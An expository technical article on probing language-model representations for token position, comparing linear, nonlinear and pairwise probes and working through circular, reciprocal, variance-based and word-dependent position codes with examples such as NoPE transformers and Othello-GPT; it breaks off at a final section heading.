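# Reading positional information from neural representations with linear, nonlinear and pairwise probes

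## What it means to read position from a representation

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. A researcher takes the vectors that a trained network computes for a text, trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them, and checks how good the predictions are on new text. Much of the early work on language models concerned grammar, such as whether a word's part of speech can be predicted from its vector. Here the property is a word's position in its sequence, which a program can label by counting, without human annotation. Although position is a simple property, one probe can recover it almost perfectly while another, trained on the same vectors, does no better than guessing.

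### Tokens, layers and the ways position gets in

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares every token with the others and mixes some of their vectors into its own, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's representation, or hidden state, at a given layer is the vector of activations the network holds for that token, which may have a thousand entries or more. Surface position is a token's index in the sequence as written, as opposed to its place in a syntactic tree or its rank in a list of named things.

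The layers of a transformer do not by themselves depend on the order of their inputs, as Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) prove in *Position Information in Transformers*. If $X$ is the matrix of input vectors, $P$ a matrix that shuffles its rows and $T$ the network, then $T(PX) = P\,T(X)$, so shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. In such a network "dog" gets the same vector in "the cat chases the dog" as in "the dog chases the cat". Designers therefore have to add information about order, and how they do so greatly affects what a probe can find.

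The oldest route is to add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The network may learn these vectors in training, one per position, or the designer may fix them in advance with sines and cosines of different wavelengths. In the sinusoidal version the entries of the vector for position $i$ are

$$PE_{(i,2j)} = \sin\!\left(i/10000^{2j/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(i,2j+1)} = \cos\!\left(i/10000^{2j/d}\right),$$

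where $d$ is the length of the vector and $j$ counts the pairs of entries. Either way, position sits in the representation from the start, summed with the word.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) applies position inside attention rather than to the token's vector. It rotates the query of one token and the key of another by angles proportional to their positions, so the result of comparing them depends on the distance between the tokens. Position can therefore reach the token's representation only indirectly, through the output of attention. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of one encoder and reports that a probe for absolute position explained 99% of the variance in the first layers when the encoder added position vectors, but between 6% and 32%, depending on the layer, when it used RoPE. The RoPE figures should not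 be assumed to hold for GPT-style models, which usually combine RoPE with another source of information about token order.

The causal mask, which restricts each token's attention to itself and the tokens before it, is a further source of positional information. It is the only source for a transformer trained without explicit positional encoding (NoPE), and it turns out to be enough. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and measured perplexity, a score of predictive uncertainty where lower is better. Perplexity was 13.10 without positional encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. When they removed the encoding from a model without a causal mask, perplexity rose from about 4 to 147. They conjecture that the mask lets the network estimate how many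 tokens precede a given token. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that the mask also makes the vectors of nearby tokens more similar than those of distant tokens. If they are right, some positional information lies in the relation between vectors, and a probe that receives one vector at a time is poorly suited to detecting it.

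### The procedure

The researcher runs text through a network with frozen weights and stores each token's representation at a chosen layer together with the token's position. The researcher then fits the probe on part of this data and scores it on the rest, which comes from different texts. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes, which have their own trainable parameters but must not alter what they measure, to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison is imperfect because a probe, unlike a thermometer, needs training data. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a probing score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data.

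A recent experiment shows what the steps look like in practice. For *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) the researchers wrote prompts that list twenty objects in lettered boxes and took the 1,280-entry representation of each box letter at layer 15 of a 30-layer model. The probe had to name the item's place in the list, from first to twentieth. They fitted it on 1,000 prompts, which yield 20,000 vectors, scored it on 1,000 others, and repeated the whole thing eight times with fresh prompts. They also shuffled the objects across places from prompt to prompt, so that no object could give its place away. (The label here is rank in a list and not surface position, though in prompts this regular the two run almost in step.)

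### Linear, nonlinear and pairwise probes

A linear probe forms weighted sums of the entries of the vector and adds a constant. If it predicts position as a number, it is a linear regression,

$$\hat p = w^\top h + b,$$

with $h$ the representation, $w$ a vector of fitted weights and $b$ the constant. If it chooses among classes, such as twenty places or sixteen stretches of the text, it is a linear classifier,

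$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per class and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

A nonlinear probe can bend its decision surface. The usual choice is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts a layer of simple units between input and output:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

An MLP probe is nonlinear because its ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero. Probes that use kernel methods or quadratic functions are also nonlinear. A probe's formula is a more reliable guide to its type than its label. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes its probe as a "two-layer linear classifier with ReLU activation in between", which is an MLP. Haviv and colleagues also used a two-layer ReLU network. Their results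 are good evidence that NoPE models hold position, but they don't show whether a linear probe would have found it.

A pairwise probe receives the representations of two tokens and predicts a relation between them: how far apart they are, or their relative order, that is, which came first. The simplest version joins the two vectors end to end and applies a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(i \text{ before } j) = \sigma\big(w^\top [h_i ; h_j] + b\big),$$

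where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. "Pairwise" describes what goes into the probe and "linear" what the probe does with it, so a pairwise probe may be either linear or nonlinear. Researchers often add features that combine the two vectors. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Contextual Representations for Dependency Relations*, who wanted to predict grammatical links, supplied the entry-by-entry product $h_i \odot h_j$ and the absolute difference $|h_i - h_j|$ along with the vectors themselves.

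### Scores and what to hold them against

For a regression the common score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in position that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (p_n - \hat p_n)^2}{\sum_n (p_n - \bar p)^2}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the mean position $\bar p$. On held-out text it can be negative, if the probe does worse than that guess. Mean absolute error is the average miss in tokens, which is easier to picture but hard to interpret without the sequence length. Over 1,024 positions, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 256. Haviv and colleagues trained a classifier over all 1,024 positions but still scored it by distance, a sensible choice because under plain accuracy a miss by one position counts the same as a miss by nine hundred.

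Accuracy also needs a baseline. When classes are equally frequent, the baseline is chance, which is one divided by the number of classes. Otherwise, it is the share of the most common class. Arthanari and colleagues, for example, divided sentences into ten stretches and had a baseline of 13.7% rather than 10%. A null result is a score that can't be distinguished from its baseline. How large a difference from the baseline must be to count as large is partly a matter of taste. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a linear probe assigned tokens to the correct one of sixteen stretches 21.7% of the time, using a compressed vector that the model stores for attention. The paper calls this barely above the chance level of 6.25%, but it is about three and a half times chance, so "near chance" seems to me the wrong description. The same kind of probe reached 37.2% on the full representation,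 so position is less accessible in the compressed vector than in the full representation.

Probes for relative order are scored by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs they put in the right order. The baseline is 50% if both orders are equally common. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, fitted a logistic regression to pairs of position vectors from the input tables of GPT-2 and BERT, not their hidden states. The error rate was 1.6% for GPT-2 and 19.7% for BERT.

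### Present, accessible, used

"The network encodes position" can mean three different things. Positional information is *present* if some function of the representation, however complex, predicts position better than guessing. It is *linearly accessible* if a linear probe of a stated kind recovers it from a stated layer with a stated amount of data. The network *uses* the information if its output depends on it.

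Presence is a matter of information theory, and the governing fact is the data-processing inequality: no computation on a signal can add information about where the signal came from. It can keep what is there or lose some. A probe computes its prediction from the representation alone, so whatever it predicts about unseen text must already have been in the vector. (One should not infer that position can only fade with depth. The inequality covers the representations of the whole sequence taken together; a single token's vector can gain position as attention brings in material from its neighbours, and in the NoPE models of Haviv and colleagues it did so within four layers.)

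The reverse inference fails. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put it as a bound,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

The representation $R$ carries at least $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ bits of information about the target $T$. Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the vector, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, its average surprise at the right answer. If the target is one of sixteen equally likely stretches of text, $H(T)$ is four bits. If the probe's cross-entropy on fresh text is three bits, the vector carries at least one bit about position, aside from sampling error, and may carry all four. The difference between the true information and this estimate is exactly the probe's own error, so a worse probe gives a lower estimate for the same vector.

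Wang and Chen used a linear regression to recover absolute position from sinusoidal vectors with an error of 0.0, yet their logistic regression put 5.1% of pairs drawn from the same vectors in the wrong order. If $w^\top h + b$ gives the position of each token, then the sign of $w^\top(h_i - h_j)$ gives the order of any two, and a logistic regression on the concatenated vectors can express that. So if theirs received both full vectors, the 5.1% error comes from the fitting, not from missing information in the vectors.

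Merely containing positional information is also a very easy condition for a representation to meet. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a network such as BERT never produces the same vector for two different tokens in context, which is plausible for real-valued vectors of this size. If so, a large enough lookup table can recover the exact position of every token. (The assumption fails where position has not yet entered the representation, as at the input of a NoPE model, where a word has the same vector wherever it appears.) They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, and I think that is right. A claim about accessibility is more informative, also because a transformer's next attention step starts with linear maps of the representation, so the network can directly access what a linear probe can recover.

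Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about what can be read from a representation has a definite meaning only relative to a model, a layer, a dataset and a definition of the feature. Their best example comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy. Changing only the labels, so that the probes told the player's own discs from the opponent's, raised accuracy to 99%. Arthanari and colleagues directly compare the presence of positional information with access to it. On the same frozen states of a recurrent network, a linear probe found the right tenth of the sentence 40.7% of the time and an MLP 48.3%.

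A probe score cannot show whether a model uses the positional information that the probe finds. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* gives the clearest example: an MLP could predict position from the vectors of an untrained network with random weights. Testing for use requires changing the representations or the input and measuring the effect on the model. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed from a language model's representations whatever linear probes could find about a grammatical property. Removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. Haviv and colleagues changed the input instead. When they shuffled the words before a chosen token, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that a NoPE model depends on word order. It is less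 clear whether the model depends on the absolute position that their probe recovered, since shuffling would also raise the loss of a model that tracked only which word follows which.

Two probes can give very different results on the same representations. In an invented example, a network's representations have two entries and positions run from 1 to 100. The position determines the vector's length, and the word determines its direction, with all directions equally common at every position. A token at position 50 might then have the vector (30, 40), (−40, 30) or (−30, −40), depending on the word. A linear regression fitted to a hundred thousand such tokens will predict about 50.5 for nearly every new one, with an $R^2$ of about 0 and an average error of 25 places. A probe that squares the two entries, adds them and takes the square root before applying its weight and constant will predict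 every position exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1.

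## Position codes that a linear probe misses

A linear regression uses very little of what a representation contains. Let $\mu_p$ be the average representation of the tokens at position $p$, taken over many texts, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the representations together. The best possible linear regression then has

$$R^2 = \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}, \qquad c = \mathrm{Cov}(h, p) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu_p, p).$$

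The vector $c$ measures how each entry of the representation rises or falls with position, and it depends on the representations only through the averages $\mu_p$. The regression works only if these averages advance steadily in some direction as position increases. If they instead move in circles, move quickly at first and then almost stop, or don't move at all, $R^2$ can be close to 0 even though the representation determines position exactly or nearly so.

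### Circular codes

Suppose a network stores position as two angles that advance at constant rates, one completing a full turn every 7 tokens and the other every 11. The representation has four entries, the sine and cosine of each angle. Two positions share both angles only if they differ by a multiple of 77, so these entries uniquely determine any position from 0 to 76.

Linear regression gets almost nothing from them. Over 77 positions both hands complete whole numbers of turns, so each entry averages zero, has variance 1/2 and is uncorrelated with the other three. The $R^2$ is then the sum of what the two circles contribute separately. For a circle of period $P$, with $N$ positions and $N$ a multiple of $P$, let $z = e^{2\pi i/P}$, so that the real and imaginary parts of $z^p$ are the cosine and the sine at position $p$. Since $z^N = 1$,

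$$\sum_{p=0}^{N-1} p\,z^p = \frac{N}{z-1}, \qquad |z-1| = 2\sin(\pi/P).$$

Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the covariances of position with the cosine and the sine, and their squares add up to $1/(4\sin^2(\pi/P))$. Dividing that by the variance of the entries, 1/2, and by the variance of position, $(N^2-1)/12$, gives

$$R^2_P = \frac{6}{(N^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/P)}.$$

With $N = 77$, this is 0.0054 for period 7 and 0.0128 for period 11, or 0.018 together. Always guessing the middle gives a root-mean-square error of 22.2 places, and the regression reduces it to 22.0.

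A linear probe reads position more accurately from a circular code that turns more slowly. A code that makes exactly one turn over the whole sequence gives an $R^2$ of 0.61. If it makes only half a turn (a case the formula doesn't cover), $R^2$ is $96/\pi^4$, about 0.986, because the cosine then falls from 1 to −1 almost in a straight line. This is also why Wang and Chen's linear regression made no errors on sinusoidal vectors. The slowest waves in that encoding have periods of tens of thousands of tokens, so their sines are almost straight lines over a few hundred positions.

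A linear classifier with 77 classes reads the two clocks without error. Give class $q$ the weights $v_q$, the four entries found at position $q$. Its score for a token at position $p$ is

$$v_q^\top v_p = \cos\frac{2\pi(p-q)}{7} + \cos\frac{2\pi(p-q)}{11},$$

which reaches 2 only when $p = q$. The best wrong class scores 1.84, so the right one always wins. There is a more general reason for this. Choosing the class whose average vector lies nearest is itself a linear classifier, since

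$$-\lVert h-\mu_q\rVert^2 = 2\mu_q^\top h - \lVert\mu_q\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2$$

and the last term is the same for every class. A linear classifier can therefore read any noiseless code that gives each position a point of its own, however crooked the path through those points.

The term "linear probe" thus covers both a regression with an $R^2$ of 0.018 and a classifier with 100% accuracy on the same vectors. A claim that a linear probe failed to find position is hard to interpret without knowing which type was used. The classifier needs more parameters than the regression (385 compared with 5). A little noise also produces large errors in its predictions, because the highest-scoring wrong class is 21 or 56 positions away from the correct one.

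A network can learn a curved position code without being designed to. The encoder in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* reserves 48 of its 768 entries for position and fills them from a learned table of 512 position vectors. Although the vectors could have spread over all 48 dimensions, two principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) held 94.1% of their variance after training. Both were slow waves, with 98.4% and 99.0% of their power in the four lowest frequency bins, which correspond to at most about two cycles over 512 positions. The positional part stayed almost two-dimensional through the layers, but its shape changed with depth as tokens from the same sentence gathered into clusters and the clusters moved further apart.

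A linear probe predicted position from this slow curve with an $R^2$ of 0.99. More surprisingly, a linear probe did just as well on the first layers of the comparison model, an ordinary encoder with learned position vectors. That model's first two components held only 23.4% of the variance and consisted mostly of fast waves, with under 0.2% of their power in the low-frequency bins.

The number of dimensions probably explains this. In a space of 720 dimensions, 512 vectors can all be linearly independent, in which case they line up in order along some direction, exactly one unit apart. A regression can find that direction even if it accounts for very little of the variance, as long as the words also vary little along it. A regression misses position coded in fast circles only if the code occupies few dimensions, like the four in the clock example. A plot of the leading components can't show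 whether the code occupies so few.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a curve with more bends, found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The curve represents the number of characters since the last line break, which is a position within a line rather than a token's surface position. A model needs this count to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 representations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, which trace something like a helix in the first three components.

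Linear regression nevertheless predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. If all 150 counts were equally common, the typical error would be about 5 characters, which is also the error that Gurnee and colleagues report for a 150-way logistic classifier. The bends seem to reduce the regression's accuracy very little, so a high $R^2$ is poor evidence that a network keeps a quantity on a straight line, as Gurnee and colleagues also note.

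A curve winding through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors. On a straight line, 150 counts spaced far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise would need a very wide range of vector lengths. Transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to roughly the same length and so compresses a line into an arc of at most half a turn.

The curve also lets an attention head detect when a line is about to end. The head rotates the curve of counts against a similar curve of line widths so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product of the count and width vectors is then largest just before the line is full. If the counts and widths lay on a single axis, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and the result would have no natural threshold.

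Some evidence suggests that the model uses this curve. When the researchers replaced a representation's component in the six dimensions with the average component for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed. Removing those dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

### Codes that bend

A single entry equal to $1/t$, where $t$ counts tokens from 1, falls at every step and so ranks all positions correctly. Over 1,024 positions a linear regression on this entry has an $R^2$ of only 0.056. The average of $1/t$ is 0.00733 and the average of $t$ is 512.5, so the covariance is $1 - 512.5 \times 0.00733 = -2.758$. The variances are 87,381 for $t$ and 0.001552 for $1/t$, which gives

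$$R^2 = \frac{2.758^2}{87{,}381 \times 0.001552} = 0.056.$$

The linear fit is poor because the first few tokens largely determine the regression's single slope. Half of the entry's total change occurs between positions 1 and 2. The fitted line, $\hat t = 525.5 - 1{,}778/t$, places the first token at position −1,252 and every token after the hundredth between 507 and 524.

The score also depends on the range of positions. The same entry gives an $R^2$ of 0.29 over 64 positions, but 0.71 over positions 101 to 1,024. A low score over a long sequence may therefore only mean that the code changes quickly at the beginning, and refitting without the first tokens is a quick way to check. Another quick check is a rank correlation, which is exactly −1 for this entry because its value always decreases with position.

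That perfect ranking requires exact arithmetic. Near position 1,000, neighbouring values of $1/t$ differ by only about one millionth, so in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, about eight neighbouring positions share a value. The precision of a code of this kind therefore falls from early tokens to late ones, whichever probe is used.

Reciprocals arise in transformers because attention computes averages. If one token carries a mark and a later token at position $t$ averages over everything up to itself, the mark contributes $1/t$ to the result. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) used this in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* to prove that the first layer of a model with a causal mask and no positional encoding (NoPE) can compute absolute position, and their proof gives the weights.

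The construction uses three entries of each vector. In the input embedding table, the first entry is 1 for every token, the second is 1 only for the special token that starts a text, and the third is 0. The attention head builds its keys from the first entry alone, so all keys are identical and, for any query, the softmax gives each of the $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$. The head builds its values from the second entry, so only the start token contributes to the weighted average, which is $1/t$. The head writes this average into the third entry, and the feed-forward MLP then turns $1/t$ into $t$.

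The steps are correct, but two details need care. A transformer layer adds the output of its feed-forward step to the existing value, so the step has to produce $t - 1/t$ to change the entry from $1/t$ to $t$. Layer normalisation between the attention and the feed-forward step would also divide $1/t$ by a number that depends on the word. The proof refers to an earlier construction that avoids this problem.

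The last step would be harder for a trained network than the theorem suggests. An MLP with ReLU units approximates a curve with straight pieces, so it needs about a thousand units to fit 1,024 positions exactly, and the final pieces have slopes of about a million. A real network seems more likely to straighten the code only roughly, and only for early positions.

Whether a linear probe succeeds here depends on where the activations are measured. Between the attention and feed-forward steps, the network holds $1/t$, and a linear regression would largely miss the position. At the layer's output, it holds $t$, and the regression would be perfect. Most probing experiments store layer outputs, so a linear probe should succeed on the full construction. Only a network that computes $1/t$ without converting it to $t$ would show the nonlinear code in those outputs.

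Converting a nonlinear position code into a linear one is useful to the network because later layers can then use it to compute the distance between two tokens. In the second theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues, the query at position $t$ contains the entries $(1, -t)$, the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$, and their dot product is $i - t$. Queries and keys are linear maps of the representation, so this construction works only if position is already linearly accessible.

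The proof also depends on the start token. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *StableMask* that if all input vectors are identical, attention returns the same output at every position, because the weights add up to 1 and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Relative encodings such as RoPE don't change this, because they alter only the weights. Their method lets the weights add up to less than 1 for early tokens, with the total rising for later ones, so that even a text of identical tokens gets outputs that grow along the sequence. In an ordinary transformer, something in the text has to differ from the rest for positions to be distinguishable. The proof uses the start token for this, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the instructions at the start of a prompt can do the same.

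Training may not find this construction. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of a trained NoPE model with those of models with explicit position encodings. The NoPE model's patterns were most similar to those of the model with T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the tokens. They were least similar to those of the models with absolute position vectors and RoPE. This is some evidence that the trained NoPE model does not rely on a counter of absolute position, but it is indirect, since quite different representations can produce similar attention patterns.

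### Codes in the spread

The size of an average over tokens can encode position, even without a start token. Let $h_t$ be the average of $t$ independent random vectors, each with $d$ entries of mean zero and variance $s^2$. Every entry of $h_t$ then has mean zero and variance $s^2/t$, so the averages shrink toward the origin as $t$ grows, equally in all directions.

The average representation is zero at every position, so $c = 0$ and the $R^2$ of a linear regression is exactly 0. A linear classifier does no better, although it did for the two codes above. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, and when all classes have the same average vector, the slope of that loss at zero weights is zero. The best fit therefore ignores the vector and gives each class a probability equal to its frequency.

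The squared length does carry the position. If the entries are normally distributed, $\lVert h_t\rVert^2$ has mean $ds^2/t$ and fluctuates around it by a fraction $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 5.1% for 768 entries. The estimate

$$\hat t = \frac{d s^2}{\lVert h_t\rVert^2}$$

is thus off by about one place at position 20 and by about 51 at position 1,000. Over 1,024 positions its $R^2$ is 0.99. Wider vectors make the estimate sharper, since the error shrinks with the square root of $d$.

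The reciprocal in that formula is essential. A probe that fits a straight line to the squared length has the same problem as with the bent code and scores 0.056. So a nonlinear probe can also fail if it has the right feature but fits the wrong curve to it.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* derives a code of this kind for a NoPE transformer with random weights. The calculation assumes 768 entries, 12 attention heads, weights with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, and random input vectors. With weights this small the scaled attention scores have a variance of only about 0.008. The softmax therefore treats all visible tokens almost alike, and each head returns nearly a plain average of the tokens so far. After two multiplications by random matrices, the attention output at position $m$ has mean zero and a variance of

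$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m} \approx \frac{0.094}{m}$$

in every entry. Without a causal mask each token would average over the whole text, and the variance would be the same everywhere. That fits the failure of unmasked models without positional encoding, which Haviv and colleagues observed.

The network then adds the attention output to the token's own input vector, whose entries have a variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$ at every position. The total variance is about 0.095 at position 1, 0.00077 at position 256 and 0.00058 at position 512. Because it flattens out, late positions become hard to tell apart. Near position 512, a 5% error in the variance shifts the estimated position by about 80 places, compared with about 26 for the attention output alone. The paper gives this flattening as the reason Haviv and colleagues found later positions harder to predict.

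Layer normalisation removes the most obvious part of this code, the length of the vectors. It subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so all vectors end up with the same length. If the vectors were simply averages of independent normal vectors, only their length would depend on position, so no probe could recover position after normalisation.

Adding the token's own vector before normalising preserves some of the positional information. The normalised vector mixes the token's vector with the averaged context in proportions that change with position. Given the variances above, the token accounts for 0.4% of the total variance at position 1 and 68% at position 512.

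The paper expresses what remains as the variance of one entry $j$ after normalisation,

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + k_j}{m\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4},$$

where $k_j$ is a sum of squares that depends on the attention weights feeding that entry. If $k_j$ is larger than $d^2\sigma^4$, the entry's variance starts above 1 and falls towards it, and if $k_j$ is smaller, the variance rises towards 1. With random weights of this size $k_j$ typically differs from $d^2\sigma^4$ by about 7%, so any single entry shows only a slight trend. A probe has to combine the squares of many entries with different weights, or use products of entries, since random matrices stretch some directions much more than others. The plain length is useless after normalisation, so anyone who looks for this code should note on which side of the normalisation they took the vectors.

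The researchers repeated the measurements on a NoPE model trained on web text. In the lowest layer, attention was still close to uniform, and the variance still fell with position much as predicted. The higher layers departed from the theory. The derivation also assumes that the input vectors are random and all different, which is not true of words in a text, so it is best taken as an account of the first layer.

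In most real texts the start token will complicate the picture. If the first vector is a fixed $b$ and the others have an average of $\mu$, then the average over $t$ tokens has the mean

$$\mu + \frac{b-\mu}{t}.$$

A nonzero $\mu$ alone doesn't help a linear regression, since it is the same at every position. But the start token shifts the mean along a straight line by an amount proportional to $1/t$, so the mean encodes position nonlinearly, in addition to the code in the spread. A linear regression over 1,024 positions could score up to 0.056 from this shift. A linear score slightly above zero is therefore compatible with a nonlinear probe reading position well from the same vectors.

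### Codes whose direction depends on the word

In all these codes position works in the same way whatever the token. It can also combine with the token's content, as in

$$h = a(t)\,u_w,$$

where the word $w$ sets the direction $u_w$ and the position sets the length $a(t)$. The invented network with vectors of length 50 at position 50 is of this type.

A linear probe can read position from the tokens of a single word if $a(t)$ is roughly linear, because it measures how far the vector extends along $u_w$. It can fail on pooled data, where one probe is fitted to the tokens of many words together. Suppose two equally common words have the representations $(t, 0)$ and $(-t, 0)$. A probe fitted to either word alone has an $R^2$ of 1, but when the words are pooled, their opposite slopes cancel and the $R^2$ is 0.

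With more words, the average representation at position $t$ is $a(t)$ times the average of the directions. If the directions average to zero and each word occurs equally often at every position, then every position again has the same average vector, so neither linear nor logistic regression recovers any positional information.

Different directions do not cancel, however, if they are all linearly independent. Some set of weights then gives the same answer for every word, and the pooled regression recovers $a(t)$ exactly. Directions cancel only when there are more words than dimensions, or when some words directly oppose one another. With 50,000 equally common words in random directions, 768 dimensions and $a(t) = t$, the pooled $R^2$ is about 0.004. Position should be easier to read from natural text, because a few hundred frequent words make up a large share of it and a probe can fit those.

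The clearest trained examples are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols, which requires the final state to record which symbol stood where. They first searched for a separate linear subspace for each position by swapping the contents of candidate subspaces between two sequences and checking whether the network then repeated the expected mixture. The search succeeded every time with states of 1,024 entries but never with 48 or 64.

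The small networks instead stored each symbol along much the same direction at every position, but at a different scale. To change the symbol at one position, the researchers added the difference between two symbol vectors, multiplied by a factor that depended on the position. The network then produced the intended sequence 83% of the time with 48 entries and 87% with 64. The researchers call this an onion representation because the positions form layers of different sizes around the same centre.

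The result comes from editing states, not from predicting position with a probe, so we don't know what $R^2$ a regression would have reached. The edits do show that trained networks can encode order in magnitudes that no fixed subspace isolates. The networks with more capacity found linear solutions, which suggests that limited capacity favours magnitude-based codes.

The scheme changes somewhat when the sequences are words instead of random symbols. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, examined a recurrent network that repeats English words, given as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). They took the change in the network's state at each phoneme as that phoneme's contribution. The contribution was largest at the first position and shrank along the word, as in the onion scheme. But the further apart two occurrences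 of the same phoneme were, the more their contributions differed in direction.

Momeni and colleagues therefore propose a spiral, in which position both shrinks and rotates the contribution. Edits to the state that included the rotation produced the intended word more often than edits based on magnitude alone, and a control experiment indicated that the gain came from the rotation itself, not the extra parameters. Fitting a separate linear probe for each phoneme removes the cancellation between phonemes in such a code, but not the rotation. How much the rotation hurts a regression depends, as with the clocks, on how far the code turns over the positions in the data.

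## Choosing which position to predict and fitting the linear probe

"Position" can mean several numbers for the same token. A word may be the 412th token of its text, 40% of the way through it, in the seventh of sixteen equal segments, the 300th word, and the name of the third item in a list. A linear probe may be able to recover one of these numbers from a network's representations but not another, so it can fail because the researcher chose the wrong label.

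Suppose a GPT-style model stores each token's absolute index perfectly along one direction. Half of the tokens in the probing data come from texts of 100 tokens and half from texts of 1,000. A linear regression then predicts the index with an $R^2$ of 1. It predicts the index divided by the length of the text with an $R^2$ of only 0.27, because the 50th token is halfway through a short text but near the start of a long one. In general this $R^2$ is about

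$$\frac{1}{1+4v^2},$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of text length across tokens divided by its mean (here 450/550). The mistake costs the same in the other direction. If the model stores the fraction and the researcher asks for the index, the score is again 0.27, since the $R^2$ of a regression on a single entry is a squared correlation.

In a GPT-style model, a token's representation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it can't store the token's exact position as a fraction of the text's length unless those tokens indicate how long the text is. The fraction is a sensible label for an encoder such as BERT, which processes the whole text at once.

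Positions can be binned by either index or fraction, and the bin width strongly affects the score. If a probe's predictions over 1,024 positions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 tokens, about 8% of them round to the exact position, but about 94% fall in the correct 64-token bin.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer GPT on sequences of legal Othello moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network, Othello-GPT, received the moves but not the board. The researchers then fitted probes to its representations to predict whether each square was empty, black or white.

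On the network trained with randomly generated games, the linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. An MLP probe's error rate on the trained network fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but it stayed above 25% on the network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

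In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", the change that cut the linear probes' error rate to about 1% in the survey by Lee and colleagues. (With the old labels it was 25% to 38%, higher than Li and colleagues found, so the experiments probably differed in some details, and the fair comparison is between the labels within one experiment.)

Why a linear probe fails on colour is easy to show. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product

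$$c = m\,t.$$

If $m$ and $t$ are independent and each takes its two values equally often, the colour is uncorrelated with either. A linear probe therefore learns nothing about the colour from a representation that stores both perfectly, while an MLP can recover it by multiplying them.

The error rates of the linear probes in the 2022 experiment fit this explanation well. About 47% of the squares were occupied, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others at random would have an error rate of 23.5%, only slightly above the linear probes' error rates.

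The MLP's success showed only that colour was a nonlinear function of what the network stored, not that the network stored the board nonlinearly. The same mistake is possible with positions in text, because a token's index is the product of its fractional position and the length of the text. In the example with texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens, a linear regression would predict the index with an $R^2$ of only 0.82, even from a representation that stored both the fraction and the length perfectly.

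When an MLP clearly beats a linear probe, separate linear probes are worth fitting within groups that might matter, such as texts of equal length. In Othello, separate probes for black's turns and white's turns would have decoded the colours, because within each group colour and ownership differ at most by a sign.

### Word index in GPT-2

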